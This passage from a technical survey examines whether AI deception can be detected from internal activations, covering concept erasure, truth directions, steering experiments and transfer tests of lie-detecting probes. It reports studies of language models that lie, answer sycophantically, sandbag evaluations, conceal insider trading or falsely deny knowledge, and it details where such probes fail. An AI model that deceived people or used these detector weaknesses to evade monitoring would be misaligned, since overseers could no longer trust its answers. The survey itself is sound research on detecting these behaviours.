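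A real activation has thousands of entries with correlated noise, so a probe's weight vector usually doesn't point along the difference between the class means. Each round of erasure removes only the weight vector's direction, so part of that difference can survive round after round. Errors in the weights from limited training data have the same effect.

Belrose and colleagues' own method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), avoids this. For a two-class label it amounts to

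h′ = h − ((w·(h − μ)) / (w·Δμ)) Δμ, with w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of all the activations. INLP measures an activation along the probe direction and subtracts along that same direction. LEACE also measures along a covariance-corrected probe direction but subtracts along Δμ, which closes the gap between the averages in one step. Among all linear edits that do so, it changes the activations least.

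The difference can be large. Belrose and colleagues tried to remove information about 18 parts of speech from BERT, an early language model. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions, and classifiers could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, the maximum number along which the averages for 18 parts of speech can differ.

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied two erasure methods, INLP and RLACE, to the same five models. RLACE is an older method that searches for a direction whose removal most damages a linear probe. Their probes separated correct from incorrect answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

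| Model | AUROC before erasure | After RLACE removed one direction | After 32 rounds of INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

Neither the INLP results nor the RLACE results alone are enough to determine how many directions carry the signal in these models. The INLP results suggest more than 32, while the RLACE results suggest one. But the RLACE results don't establish that there is only one, because, as Cho and colleagues point out, removing one direction is enough to defeat a linear probe whether the underlying mechanism has one dimension or eight.

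They also trained probes inside small subspaces chosen for their covariance with the label. In all eleven models they tried, AUROC peaked at between two and eight dimensions, 0.02 to 0.07 higher than with one. Adding more dimensions lowered it. In GPT-2, for example, it fell from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32. But a linear probe inside an eight-dimensional subspace is still a single direction in the full activation space. The extra dimensions let training find a better direction, so the improvement is not a reason to use several probes.

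Cho and colleagues use a swapping test to set an upper limit on the number of dimensions. The test learns a small set of dimensions such that swapping their values between a correct and an incorrect answer flips a classifier's prediction. The best results came with one to five dimensions, and a single dimension was within about 0.01 AUROC of the best in all five models. Because the classifier reads the activations, the limit applies to how many dimensions a detector needs, not how many the language model itself uses.

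### Information that survives linear erasure

Information can remain in a model's activations even when a linear probe performs at chance. Marks and Tegmark found opposite truth directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements in a smaller model. In an equal mixture of the two kinds, true and false statements could have nearly the same average activation, in which case INLP would stop after a round or two. A gated detector could still distinguish true statements from false ones within each kind.

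*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of this in medical images. Hospitals sometimes share a model's activations for chest X-rays instead of the images, and they may want to hide whether a patient has a chest tube. The researchers used LEACE to equalize the average activations for patients with and without tubes. Classifiers could still detect the tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, because the averages matched across all patients but not within each diagnosis. An attacker who knew the diagnosis could exploit that difference. Similarly, a lie detector given the topic of a response might still detect lies after erasure.

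The guarantee also holds only on the data used to fit the eraser, since new data will have slightly different averages. It applies to convex losses, not to AUROC. Suppose honest responses always score 0 on some direction, while deceptive ones score 1 three-quarters of the time and −3 otherwise. Both classes average 0, so logistic regression would ignore this direction even though its AUROC is 0.75.

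### Truth and negation

Before these erasure studies, one well-known failure had already suggested that truth takes up more than one dimension. Probes that learned from affirmative statements often fell below chance on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this with two directions. One, call it g, separates true from false statements of both kinds. The other, q, also separates true from false, but its sign flips when the statement contains a negation. In simplified form,

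activation = baseline + τg + τπq

where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and π is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. True and false affirmative statements therefore differ by 2(g + q), and true and false negated statements by 2(g − q).

A difference-of-means probe that learns only from affirmative statements points along g + q. On negated statements, its average gap between true and false is proportional to

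(g + q)·(g − q) = |g|² − |q|²

The gap is negative if q is longer than g, which inverts the probe, and zero if the two are equally long. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels q and leaves g. So two dimensions are enough to make a narrowly trained probe fail badly, even though one well-chosen direction, g, works on both kinds of statement.

Bürger and colleagues found this two-dimensional pattern in Gemma 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B. They used it to build a detector that finds one direction for truth and another that separates affirmative from negated statements, then fits a classifier to the two scores. The algorithm produces a weighted sum of the two scores, according to *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), so the finished detector is again a single direction. They trained it on simple statements and tested whether it could recognize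 lies that a model told in 52 more realistic scenarios. Bürger's summary of *Truth is Universal* reports 95% accuracy on this test, against 79% for ordinary logistic regression. The conference version reports 93.8% for the detector.

Bürger concedes that g might be a mixture of several features rather than one basic feature of the model. If so, a change in the data that affected only some of those features could still break the detector. Later studies have found more such failures, and Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) note in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that these failures cast doubt on whether truth directions are universal.

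### Different kinds of truth

Negation is only one way for statements to differ. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared five types of truth in Llama 3.3 70B:

- definitional, such as the number of sides of a triangle
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as what follows from a = b and b = c
- fictional, such as who carried the One Ring to Mordor
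- ethical, meaning whether an action was wrong

For every type except the ethical one, another model wrote about 600 true claims and turned them into false ones. The ethical examples came from an existing dataset. Ying and colleagues also used three older deception tests involving insider trading, role-play and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a task).

They then built two harder datasets. The first contains sycophantic lies. The model answered science and mathematics questions, then saw each question again with an expert's biography and the answer that expert had chosen. If the model switched from its original answer to the expert's, they counted the new answer as a lie. In the matching honest cases, the expert had chosen the model's original answer. The model changed its answer on 8.5% of the questions.

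Some of these switches may not be lies. Changing an answer because a professor of physics disagrees can be sincere, and the model switched more often when it was less confident, as a sincere reasoner would. Ying and colleagues kept only answers that the model had originally given a probability above one half. They got similar results when they kept only questions that it had first answered correctly. Either filter makes sincere switches less likely but doesn't rule them out.

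In the second dataset, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user therefore expects a false statement, and a true one is labeled a lie. This label is disputable, since by most definitions a model that states a fact it believes is not lying. But the dataset does distinguish a probe that tracks facts from one that tracks whether the model is doing what the user asked.

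Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. Probes for the five truth types also worked well on each other's data, but they scored only around 0.55 on the sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted data scored about 0.28 on the truth types. A score that far below chance makes sense if the probe partly tracks factual truth, because its training labels swapped true and false.

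One probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each dataset as the best individual probe. One direction at one layer was therefore enough to detect every kind of lie in the collection, even though training on a single kind rarely produced that direction. So a probe's failure to transfer from one kind of lie to another is weak evidence that the two kinds share no direction. However, the joint probe was trained on examples of every kind, so we can infer little from its success about how well it would detect a kind missing from its training data.

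### Comparing probe directions

Probes that transfer well to each other can still point in very different directions. Researchers usually compare directions with the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for vectors at right angles. In Ying and colleagues' data, it explained only 56% of the variation in how well a probe transferred (R² = 0.56). They replaced it with a version that takes the covariance Σ of the test data into account:

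(w₁·Σw₂) / √((w₁·Σw₁)(w₂·Σw₂))

This explained 98%.

The correction matters because most of the 8,192 dimensions in this model's activations hardly vary. Weights on those dimensions change the angle between two probes but barely affect their scores. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 10 and another, uncorrelated with it, has a standard deviation of 0.1. The directions (1, 5) and (1, −5) have an ordinary cosine of −0.92, so they look almost opposite. Their weighted cosine is 0.995, because nearly all the variation in both probes' scores comes from the first coordinate.

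The weighted cosine is the ordinary correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. This makes the 98% less surprising, because a probe trained on the test domain is almost perfect there, and agreeing with it is close to agreeing with the correct labels. The measure requires a probe trained on the new domain, and therefore labels from that domain, so it can explain why a detector failed on new data but can't predict the failure in advance.

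Ying and colleagues used the same comparisons to study post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant. Before post-training, probes for four of the truth types detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in both the 70-billion and the 8-billion-parameter Llama models. In the chat versions, the AUROC was lower, at 0.62 for the 70-billion model and 0.59 for the 8-billion model. Two pairs of Qwen models showed a similar change, but only when the probes were trained with a stronger penalty on large weights, so the effect depends partly on how the probes are trained.

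They suggest that this shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The shift could equally be a by-product of the sycophancy, and comparing models before and after post-training can't show which is true.

### General and specific directions

Joint training shows that a common direction exists. Ying and colleagues ran INLP in two stages to find directions that work for only one kind of truth. They first trained probes on all the domains together and removed each direction they found. They then ran INLP on what remained, separately for each domain.

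The first direction from the joint stage had accuracies ranging from 85% on logical claims to 100% on insider trading, and the next few also worked across domains. Each direction from the second stage did well on its own domain but was mostly near chance on the others. Ying and colleagues conclude from this that some truth directions are general, some are specific to one domain, and others work in several domains but not all.

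The researchers chose how many directions to remove at each level. One version of the analysis removed 14 shared directions before looking for specific ones, and another removed 21, so these numbers are not estimates of how many truth directions the model has. The later general directions may also be leftovers of the first, as in the example with coordinates A and B.

The specific directions might not represent truth at all. Many of the false claims were made by adding "not" or "never" to a true one, or by changing a number. Once the general directions are erased, a probe may use such cues instead, and these could easily differ between domains. Ying and colleagues accept that their model-written data may contain them. Steering gives some evidence that the specific directions matter, since most of them slightly strengthened the model's preference for correct answers while a general one weakened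 it.

To look for the directions in between, they erased one truth type with LEACE and trained new probes on each of the others. Every new probe was still perfect on its own domain but now transferred to only some of the other domains, and which ones depended on the type erased. The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem because LEACE removes only one direction for a two-class label, so a second truth type becomes unreadable only if its difference of means is parallel to the one removed. The selective transfer failures are more informative because they show that the domains overlap to different degrees.

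Ying and colleagues then estimated which domains share directions. They assumed that the amount by which a probe's AUROC exceeds 0.5 is the sum of contributions from every group of domains that includes both its training and test domains. They also assumed that erasing a domain removes the contributions of every group containing it. Most of the estimated capacity was in groups of three to six domains, and little was in directions shared by all domains or specific to one. Adding the contributions is a rough approximation because AUROC flattens out as it approaches 1, so two equally strong contributions don't produce twice the improvement of one.

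### What this means for combining signals

All the directions that INLP finds at one layer are parts of the same activation, and averaging linear probes at one layer is equivalent to using a single linear probe. Finding a hundred directions is therefore no reason to average a hundred probes there.

Perpendicular directions can also have correlated errors, and counting INLP rounds doesn't measure that correlation. In the example with A and B, INLP finds two exactly perpendicular directions, but the noise in their scores correlates at 0.28.

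Redundant copies of the signal could still help on new data. If a change of topic or format breaks one copy, a detector that also uses another might keep working. Erasure experiments cannot show whether both copies would fail or one would still work, because they test every direction on the same kind of data used to find it.

Erasing a concept at one layer also doesn't show whether other layers hold copies of it. Belrose and colleagues' concept scrubbing procedure could help. It fits an eraser at the first layer, passes the altered activations to the second, fits another eraser there, and continues through the last layer. When they used it to erase part-of-speech information in Llama 7B, the model's error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left the error unchanged.

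For honesty, one could train a new probe at each layer just before erasing. If later layers only carried the signal forward, the new probes would stay near chance after the first successful erasure. If their accuracy recovered, later layers would be supplying readable information again. This would not prove that the model had a second copy, since a layer can convert information that survived in nonlinear form into a form a linear probe can read.

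## Intervention experiments: which directions, heads and neurons affect honesty

A probe can pick up information that the model never uses. To test whether a direction affects the model's answers, researchers change the activations as the model runs and compare its output with and without the change. They have changed answers this way through many directions and attention heads, including heads where probes find little.

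### Adding and removing a direction

There are two common edits. Adding a direction v of length 1 pushes every activation the same way:

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength of the push. Removing the direction subtracts whatever the activation has along v, with the same formula as INLP. But INLP trains a new probe on the altered activations, whereas here they go back into the model and the later layers compute from them.

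Adding a small push αv to an activation changes the output by about α(g·v), where g is the gradient, the direction in which the output is most sensitive to the activation. How well v works as a probe depends instead on the gap between the class averages along v and the noise along v. The gradient need not point in the same direction as the difference between the averages.

Suppose the deceptive and honest average activations differ by (1, 1), but the later layers use only the first coordinate. A probe can then detect lies along (0, 1), but pushing the activations in that direction doesn't change the output. Pushing them along (1, −1) does change the output, even though a probe can't detect lies along that direction because the averages don't differ there.

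### Concept cones

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, looked for regions of directions that control whether a model accepts a simple statement as true. They borrowed the concept cone from earlier work on how models refuse requests. A cone has k perpendicular directions as its axes and contains every combination of them with non-negative weights. A one-dimensional cone is a single direction.

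In their experiments, a model reads a statement such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and has to answer Yes or No. The statements concern cities, chemical symbols and classes of animals. Training searches for axes that minimize a weighted sum of three losses:

- The addition loss is low if adding the direction makes the model answer Yes to false statements.
- The removal loss is low if removing the direction makes the model answer No to true statements.
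- The retention loss is low if the model continues ordinary instructions much as it did before, over 30 tokens.

Yu and colleagues then drew 64 random mixtures from each cone and intervened with each one. Their answer-switching rate is the share of correctly answered statements that the model gets wrong after the intervention. The table gives this rate in percent, averaged over the mixtures. The first row shows the result for the ordinary difference-of-means direction.

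| Dimensions of the cone | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Two | 100 | 100 | 45.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Three | 53.7 | 100 | 67.2 | 100 | 98.6 |
| Four | 43.1 | 98.6 | 78.9 | 100 | 91.2 |
| Five | 27.1 | 97.3 | 65.3 | 100 | 100 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that at least five dimensions control truth judgements in Qwen 7B and Gemma 9B. They suggest that in the smaller models, the extra dimensions start to capture unrelated features.

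The test covers only yes-or-no answers to simple facts that the model has no reason to lie about. It may not isolate truth, because both the addition and the removal loss reward a direction that makes Yes more likely when present and less likely when absent, and a direction for agreement would also do that. When Yu and colleagues let the models use their whole vocabulary, some answered "Sí" or "Nein", which is consistent with either a truth direction or an agreement direction. Asking "Is this statement false?" would distinguish them, because a truth direction should then push the model towards No. The researchers also found no meaningful cone for sentiment in film reviews, so the method does not work for every concept.

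A single mechanism could also explain why all five axes work. Five perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with the same direction g. Any mixture of them without negative weights then also has a positive cosine with g, so if g affects the answer, a push along any such mixture moves the answer the same way. Removing a direction v can act as a push too, because it subtracts everything along v, including the part that true and false statements have in common. The random mixtures are also similar to each other. If the weights are uniform random numbers, two mixtures from a five-dimensional cone have a cosine of about 0.75, so 64 successes are far from 64 independent results.

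Yu and colleagues offer one more piece of evidence for extra dimensions, but it probably reveals little about the model they tested, Gemma 9B. The first axis has a cosine of 0.12 to 0.23 with the difference-of-means direction, and the other axes have a cosine of zero to seven decimal places. Two random directions in the model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.017 in magnitude, so zeros this exact probably come from the way the method builds the axes.

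### Steering with general and specific directions

One probe direction could detect every kind of lie in Ying and colleagues' collection, but pushing along a general direction did not make the model more truthful. Ying and colleagues tested this in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 1,024 short factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

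log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Directions specific to one domain raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small. If the correct answer had been 3 times as likely as the wrong one, a specific direction would typically make it 3.15 times as likely, and the general direction would make it 2.8 times as likely. The effects were largest where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer (about +0.10 and −0.11, respectively) and minimal where it favoured the wrong one, so the edits changed the model's confidence but rarely its answer. The helpful directions made the wrong answer less likely and left the probability of the correct answer unchanged.

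The test may have disadvantaged the general direction, which was trained partly on sycophantic lies, because the test questions contained no user to flatter. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. The directions might rank differently on a test of sycophancy.

Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the output. A probe can still detect the mixture because its score adds up the parts. Pushing activations along the mixture divides the change among all the specific directions, including some that don't matter for the question or that shift the answer the wrong way. A probe could also work where an intervention fails if an earlier layer has already determined the answer. A later activation may then hold a record of the decision that no subsequent layer uses, so a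 probe can detect the record but changing it has no effect.

A lie detector can work as long as the signal is present, even if the model doesn't use it. But further training might remove an unused signal without visibly changing the model's behaviour, and the detector would then fail without warning.

### Inference-Time Intervention

In 2023, researchers had a more optimistic picture, in which a small set of attention heads carried truthfulness and could be adjusted directly. It came from Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They worked with LLaMA 7B, an early open model with 32 layers of 32 heads each, and proceeded in three steps:

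1. Train a separate linear probe on the output of each of the 1,024 heads, using true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions.
2. Rank the heads by how accurate their probes are on answers left out of training.
3. While the model writes, shift the output of the best 48 heads towards the truthful side at every token.

The shift for each head is ασv, where v is the head's truthful direction and σ is the standard deviation of its activations along v. Because each shift is constant, the shifts in one layer add up to a single fixed vector in the residual stream.

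Probes on many individual heads did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3% accuracy. A single probe on all 1,024 heads reached 84.4%, only about one percentage point higher. The heads may carry mostly the same information, or the joint probe may not have captured everything they add, since it had 131,072 weights to fit from fewer than 5,000 examples.

The effect on the model's answers was much larger. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA 7B that follows instructions, the main score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. This score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so that a model can't do well by always replying "I have no comment". Li and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the shift in the original LLaMA 7B:

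| Shift | Truthful × informative |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5% |
| Random directions, best heads | 31.2% |
| Probe weights, best heads | 34.8% |
| Difference of means, best heads | 42.3% |
| All heads, without selection | 35.4% |

The difference of means worked better than the probe's own weights, as expected if a classifier tilts its direction away from the feature to reduce interference. With the same directions and settings, accuracy on three other question sets rose by 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points. TruthfulQA mostly tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, so these experiments don't test lying with a motive.

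The gap between the selected heads and all heads seemed to show that truthfulness is localized to a few places. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested that inference with Alpaca. They first repeated the comparison with 16 heads and found, as expected, that editing the heads with the best probes worked far better than editing 16 random ones. But the method uses the same activations to rank the heads and to estimate the directions. At a head where true and false answers barely differ, the estimated direction is mostly noise, so pushing activations along it fails even if a better direction at that head would work.

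So they searched for the best possible intervention at each set of heads by training it directly to make truthful answers more likely and false ones less likely. Intervening on the 16 selected heads then worked about as well as fine-tuning across the model's attention layers, but the 16 random heads often did equally well. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were each enough on their own, though none of the five had an accurate probe.

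Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the behaviour is located where the edit was made. However, their own edits were not entirely local. They changed only the chosen heads, but the strength of each edit could depend on the outputs of all the heads in the same layer, so an edit to a head with no truth signal could still use signals from its neighbours. The experiment shows that many heads can be used to push the model towards truthful answers, but not that the information about truth is everywhere. The heads with the best probes kept a slight advantage only in changing the probabilities of fixed multiple-choice answers.

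*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that successfully editing a component doesn't show that it was necessary or the best place to edit. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues warn that both probes and causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. They recommend testing each finding against explicit alternatives. For honesty, these alternatives should include equally well-optimized edits to random heads.

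### Single neurons

Besides attention heads, each layer has a block of neurons. For each token, a neuron computes one number, multiplies its fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the residual stream. Each neuron's vector can therefore serve as a steering direction, with a strength that the model already computes.

In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on truthfulness. They identified neurons that respond to truthfulness across subjects, in models of several sizes. When they suppressed the neurons they had found with TruthfulQA, the models did worse on TruthfulQA and on other benchmarks, which is evidence that the neurons matter beyond one dataset. But scores would also fall if the models lost access to facts, so the lower scores don't establish that the models became less honest.

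Two publications from late 2026 have revived interest in neurons generally. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons have an understandable job and that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation) in one 32-billion-parameter model have one main job. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on what counts as a single job.

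*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. In the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of them represented something related to the fact.

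Neither publication tests honesty. Cammarata examines whether people can understand neurons, and Shone and Dunlap study concepts and factual recall. If honesty resembles factual recall, it will also depend on many neurons, each with an understandable role, but that is an extrapolation.

Probes would still face interference even if every neuron had a single purpose. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model in Shone and Dunlap's example has about 459,000 neurons, all writing into a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so their vectors have to overlap.

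Neurons can also be more effective for steering than for detection. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Models also use many neurons at once. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the main blocks of a 35-billion-parameter model, leaving 320 active neurons per layer for each token. The model's error in predicting text rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on added error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in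 the largest, but the number needed per token grew about twentyfold. Because lies are rare in ordinary text, the discarded activations could matter for honesty while barely affecting average prediction error.

### How localized the active part is

The signal that probes can read is unevenly spread across a model. In LLaMA 7B, some heads supported accurate probes and many did not, and in Yu and colleagues' models the most effective single directions lay between 60% and 75% of the way through the layers. Researchers can change the answers from a much wider range of places. The residual stream helps to explain this, because a change to almost any head's output is added to the same running total, and later layers can respond to it regardless of its source.

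To find where a model itself produces honest answers, researchers would instead have to disable one set of components and show that honesty suffers while knowledge doesn't, and that disabling other sets of the same size has no such effect. They would also need to test the model in situations where it has a reason to lie, which questions about misconceptions and simple facts don't provide. Until someone does this, good steering results at a head or layer are a poor reason to put a probe there, and the probe's accuracy on new kinds of lies is a better guide.

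## Transfer tests: how single directions fare on new data

In a transfer test, researchers train a probe on one collection of lies and then use it, with its weights unchanged, on another. These tests matter because nobody can collect labelled examples of every kind of lie a detector might be used on. Single directions have done almost perfectly in some tests and far worse than chance in others. Adding more signals would fix some of these failures, but most come from the training data.

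### The best result for a single direction

The strongest evidence for a single direction comes from Apollo Research's probe. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on simple data and tested them on more realistic deception by Llama 3.3 70B, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

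One of their two training sets contained responses to simple role-playing scenarios. The other consisted of pairs, which *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes. In each pair, the same factual statement appears twice as the model's reply, once after the prompt "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and once after a prompt that asks for a deceptive person instead. The researchers supply the reply themselves, and the probe learns to tell which prompt came before it.

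The probe does not read the last five tokens of the reply, so its input may stop at "The blue whale is the", before the word that makes the sentence true or false. Because both copies have the same words, the probe can only use what the prompt changed inside the model, which Natarajan and colleagues interpret as an intent to deceive.

None of these pairs involves trading or safety tests, so the transfer is impressive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still judged that "current performance is insufficient as a robust defence against deception".

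The 1% false-positive rate applies to chats unrelated to deception, but honest responses in a scenario about insider trading may score much higher than ordinary chat. The published figures allow a rough estimate of the false-positive rate in such scenarios, assuming that the scores follow bell curves with equal spread and that the lowest AUROC and lowest recall came from the same dataset. An AUROC of 0.96 then puts the average deceptive response about 2.5 standard deviations above the average honest one. A threshold that catches 95% of the deceptive responses is only 0.83 standard deviations above the honest average, so the probe flags about 20% of the honest responses. With an AUROC of 0.999 and a recall of 99%, it flags about 2%.

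Other tests of the same method have had more mixed results. Natarajan and colleagues report that these probes often flag harmless fiction and role-play. In Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model, their version averaged an AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets. It scored 0.984 when the model had to convince a user of something false, 0.518 on sandbagging, and 0.374 on one set of questions where the model was under pressure to contradict what it knew. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports a median balanced accuracy of 0.84 for the Apollo probe across 31 models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the probe's recall and the share of honest responses it does not flag.

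### Denials of hazardous knowledge

Liars' Bench contains 72,863 honest and lying responses in seven datasets, all written by the four models under test or by fine-tuned versions of them. *Beyond Liars' Bench* used four of the datasets:

- **Convincing game:** the model tries to persuade the user of something false about itself.
- **Gender secret:** a fine-tuned model knows the user's gender but denies knowing it.
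- **Harm-pressure choice:** in a harmful context, the model gives a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question that it otherwise answers correctly.
- **Knowledge denial:** the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it has shown elsewhere that it knows.

The researchers trained their probes on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, another collection of lies. They read the activations of Mistral Small at two depths, about 20% and 66% of the way through the layers. The table gives the AUROC at each depth, shallower first.

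| Dataset | Logistic regression | Difference of means | Quadratic | Follow-up question | Follow-up question, trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.62 / 0.44 | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.54 / 0.55 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Gender secret | 0.40 / 0.56 | 0.44 / 0.50 | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.43 / 0.29 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.62 / 0.31 | 0.52 / 0.38 | 0.47 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.82 |
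| Knowledge denial | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.14 / 0.19 | 0.16 / 0.12 | 0.42 / 0.12 | 0.94 / 0.95 |

Reading a deeper layer helped logistic regression on the first two datasets. On the third it turned a weak but useful probe into an inverted one, and on the knowledge denials it changed almost nothing. The quadratic probe adds products of activation entries to the linear score:

s(h) = w·h + hᵀWh + b

This allows it to respond to combinations of signals, which no single direction can do. It failed on the knowledge denials just as badly.

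The probe in the last column reads a token that comes after a further question, "Was your last response deceptive?", with "No" already filled in as the answer. Because it doesn't read the response itself, its score may not show that the signal was in the model all along. The fair comparison is with the column before it, where the probe reads the same token but was trained on other data. At the deeper layer, training on the right dataset raised the score from 0.12 to 0.95. Even the 0.95 may partly reflect features peculiar to the dataset, since the probe was trained on half of it and tested on the other half.

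One such feature is the wording. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, examined the knowledge denials of Llama 3.3 70B, on which the benchmark's own probe scored 0.12. Of the 139 lies, 125 were statements that the model didn't know the answer. A rule that flags every such statement, without looking at any activations, gets an AUROC of 0.916. For a yes-or-no rule like this one,

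AUROC = ½ + ½ × (share of lies flagged − share of honest responses flagged)

so only about 7% of the honest responses can have been denials. The opposite rule, which treats every denial as a sign of honesty, would get 0.084. A score of 0.12 is therefore roughly what one would expect from a probe that responds mainly to the wording and takes denials as honest.

At Llama's middle layer, a probe trained the same way ranked these lies well, but it still caught none of them when the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary answers. The good ranking might also come from the wording, which this time would have pushed the scores in the right direction. To rule this out, Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies and 112 honest responses that all consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer." Their main detectors, built by contrasting deceptive and honest role-play, did no better on these than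 random directions.

A direction for knowledge worked better. The researchers took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, put the same denial after each, and subtracted one group's average activation from the other's. This direction separated the identically worded lies from honest denials in two models and narrowly in a third, but not in the fourth. The lies and honest denials followed different questions, so differences in topic may have helped separate them. Even so, at least two models seem to have a usable signal, and it concerns what the model knows more than whether it is being deceptive.

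*Beyond Liars' Bench* also tested probes on the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of many features, most of them inactive at any moment. This is meant to separate features that superposition has packed together. In Gemma 2 27B, logistic regression on 131,072 such features scored 0.67 on the convincing game, the same as on the original activations. On the knowledge denials it scored 0.31, compared with 0.35 on the original activations. If interference between features were the main obstacle, the autoencoder should have helped, unless it failed to separate the features that matter.

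The kind of lie in the training data mattered more. At the deeper layer, a probe trained on fabrications did best on the convincing game, and one trained on omissions did best on both harm-pressure datasets. Training on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations never gave the best result. The mixture presumably contained fewer examples of each kind, since the total was 1,000.

More training data of the same kind doesn't fix transfer either. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, probes with the most data and full access to the model averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on new types. Adding training examples lowered the average on new types by 0.015 to 0.028, probably because the extra examples teach the probe more about features found only in the training type. Ying and colleagues found that transfer between types of truth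 is similarly selective.

### Smaller models and the choice of tokens

In 2026, an independent researcher tested probes on five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using responses that Apollo Research had released. The probes' average AUROCs were between 0.88 and 0.91 on new examples from the dataset they were trained on, but their average across 30 tests on other datasets was 0.468. The probes trained on role-play did worst on sandbagging, with AUROCs between 0.16 and 0.27. Llama 3.3 70B, not the small models, had written the responses, so the results are only weak evidence of how well probes detect a model's own lies.

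A follow-up on a 3-billion-parameter model found that the result depended heavily on which tokens were averaged. A probe that averaged the whole response scored 0.22 on sandbagging, while one that averaged only the last four tokens scored 0.58. When the researcher replaced each response with a one-sentence template containing the same answer, the first probe's score rose to 0.43 and the second's fell to 0.39. Because each probe was trained with its own way of averaging, the experiment can't separate how averaging affects training from how it affects applying the probe.

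The choice of layer may matter as much as the choice of tokens. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, also tried to transfer a probe from role-play to sandbagging. Their AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B was 0.606, compared with 0.157 for the same model in the independent test. Both studies averaged over the whole response, but Yoo and Skapars used a layer about halfway through the model, while the independent researcher used one about a quarter of the way through. The studies also scaled the activations and labelled some responses differently, so the layer is only one possible cause of the gap.

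### Early layers can have the wrong sign

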